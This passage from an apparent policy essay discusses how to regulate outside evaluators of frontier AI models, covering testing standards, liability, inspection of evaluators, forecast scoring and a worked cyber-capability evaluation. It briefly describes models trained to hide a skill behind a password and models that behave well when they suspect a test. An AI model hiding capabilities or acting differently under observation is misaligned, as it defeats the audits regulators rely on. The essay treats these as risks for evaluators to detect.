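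A weak standard could be worse than none. If a law accepted 50 attempts with a limit of 2 million tokens, evaluators who did only that would have a complete defence, even after better models could use 20 million. A standard that described a stopping point would last longer. For example, it could require evaluators to keep doubling the token limit until the model's score stopped improving. This would cost more for some models than for others, and evaluators would need to charge accordingly.

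The standard could also have an expiry date. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An expiry date would be fairer, because evaluators would know in advance when they had to change their methods.

### Protecting evaluators who look and report

Evaluators may hesitate to look for dangers that are hard to find because, as Reffett's experiment suggests, searching and failing can bring extra blame. Courts could help by refusing to treat an evaluator's decision to test for a danger as proof that it was careless about that danger. Similarly, American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because owners might otherwise leave the danger in place. The protection for evaluators should depend on publishing the test and its result, so that it does not cover an evaluator that found a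 serious problem and kept quiet.

Evaluators need protection from developers too. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would be more balanced if it also covered good-faith warnings that turned out to be wrong.

Developers can do some of this without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers promise in writing not to sue evaluators or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. A developer could keep that promise and still not invite the evaluator again.

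### Inspecting evaluators' work

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, re-examines a sample of each large firm's audits every year and publishes many of the failings it finds. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out for years, so researchers could compare auditors open to inspection with those that were not. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls.

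More cautious wording could explain the additional warnings, but it cannot easily explain why these auditors' clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that admitted the inspectors may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter regulators of their own. The 2002 law that created the PCAOB also required more extensive audit procedures, so we can't tell how much of the later improvement in American going-concern opinions came from inspection.

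Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could set standards, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. They also suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let officials order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

Weil doubts that a government could inspect AI evaluators well, because inspectors would need enough expertise to correct the evaluators, and governments would be using private evaluators because they lack that expertise. This may be too pessimistic, since noticing that an evaluator gave up after 20 attempts takes less skill than designing the test. However, inspectors who check only what is easy to check will encourage evaluators to produce tidy files.

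In Illinois, the developer can stop the auditor from keeping notes, so there may be no files to inspect. The same auditor could lose its designation in California for failing to keep adequate documentation. A sensible compromise would be to store the auditor's notes at the developer's offices, sealed so that only an inspector or a court could open them.

### Scoring both kinds of error

All the rules so far could still leave an evaluator better off warning too often. Britain's targets for radiologists cover both false alarms and missed problems. An AI regulator could do the same by asking evaluators to attach a probability to each conclusion and then checking those probabilities against what happened.

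A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an evaluator believes there is a 5% chance that a stronger team could get a model past the threshold. If it states 5%, its expected score is

0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475.

If an evaluator hedges and states 30%, its expected score rises to 0.11. In general, an evaluator that believes p and states s adds (s − p)² to its expected score, so it gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability it believes.

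This score barely penalizes understating a small risk, though. An evaluator that believed the risk was 5% but reported zero would have an expected score of 0.05, hardly worse than the 0.0475 it would get for reporting 5%. For rare catastrophes, a regulator might prefer a logarithmic score, which imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who states 0% for an event that then happens.

The regulator also needs outcomes to score forecasts against. It could pay a second team to retest a random sample of models, but if that team also failed to reach the threshold, this would not prove that the first evaluator's warning was wrong. Asking evaluators to forecast the retest result avoids this problem. The retest would settle a forecast such as "There is a 5% chance that your team will pass the threshold in three months", although this is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous.

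Researchers can train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. A regulator could also check an evaluator by sending it ten of these models and ten with no hidden skill, then counting the misses and false alarms. Evaluators might recognise the test models and try harder than usual, and a skill hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that arose naturally. Even so, the test is one of the few ways to learn an evaluator's false-alarm rate before anything goes wrong.

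### One evaluation under these rules

To see how the rules might work together, suppose a developer wants to release a model in June, and the law requires an outside opinion on whether the model can break into company networks without human help. The law sets the threshold at success in 20% of attempts on realistic simulated networks.

The table gives minimum requirements for the work. The numbers are illustrative, and an actual standard would need trials to set them.

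| Minimum requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Six weeks with the release version, with safeguards off and written reasoning visible | Blaming a weak result on poor access |
| Twelve unfamiliar networks, with ten attempts on each | Drawing a conclusion from a handful of attempts |
| Three different sets of tools and instructions, tried first on practice networks | Testing the model with a setup that holds it back |
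| A week of extra training on similar tasks | Missing a skill that the model is hiding or seldom uses |
| A higher token limit for any attempt still making progress | Stopping the model just before it succeeds |
| A check of how often the model suspects a test | Treating good behaviour in tests as typical |
| Sealed notes and transcripts, kept for five years | Leaving an inspector with nothing to examine |

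Suppose the model takes over the network in 3 of the 120 attempts. The report could then read: "In our opinion, the June version does not reach the threshold. It succeeded in 3 of 120 attempts, and the threshold is 24. We estimate a 6% chance that a second team with the same access will reach the threshold within three months."

The 6% is the evaluator's judgment, not a statistical result. If all 120 attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate above 7% would do this badly less than one time in twenty. But attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together, and the evaluator may have overlooked a better way to prompt the model. The evaluator should explain how much each doubt contributed to its estimate. It could add "we cannot rule out significant assistance to attackers" only if it also named the assistance it had in mind and the evidence for it.

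Suppose the developer refuses to allow the extra training. The evaluator would have to write: "We reached no conclusion because the developer did not allow extra training. Without it, the model succeeded in 3 of 120 attempts. A week of training would settle the question." The developer could publish this report but would not have met its legal duty, so it would have to allow the training or delay the release.

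The regulator and the developer's insurer could both rely on the report, even if it carried a disclaimer. The evaluator would owe nothing for an honest mistake if it had met every minimum. If it had skipped one, it would be liable up to a cap that its own insurance could cover, perhaps $10m. The developer could not sue the evaluator over a good-faith warning. The regulator would have a second team repeat one evaluation in ten, chosen at random, and would score the 6% against the result.

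A bioweapons evaluation would be harder to fit into this scheme, because nobody can let a model attempt the actual dangerous task 120 times. The evaluator might instead measure how much the model helps biology students with harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. The retest could show whether that measurement was right, but experts would still have to judge what it implies about weapons. A law should let the evaluator describe the uncertainty in that judgment in its own words, as long as it keeps the description separate from the test result.
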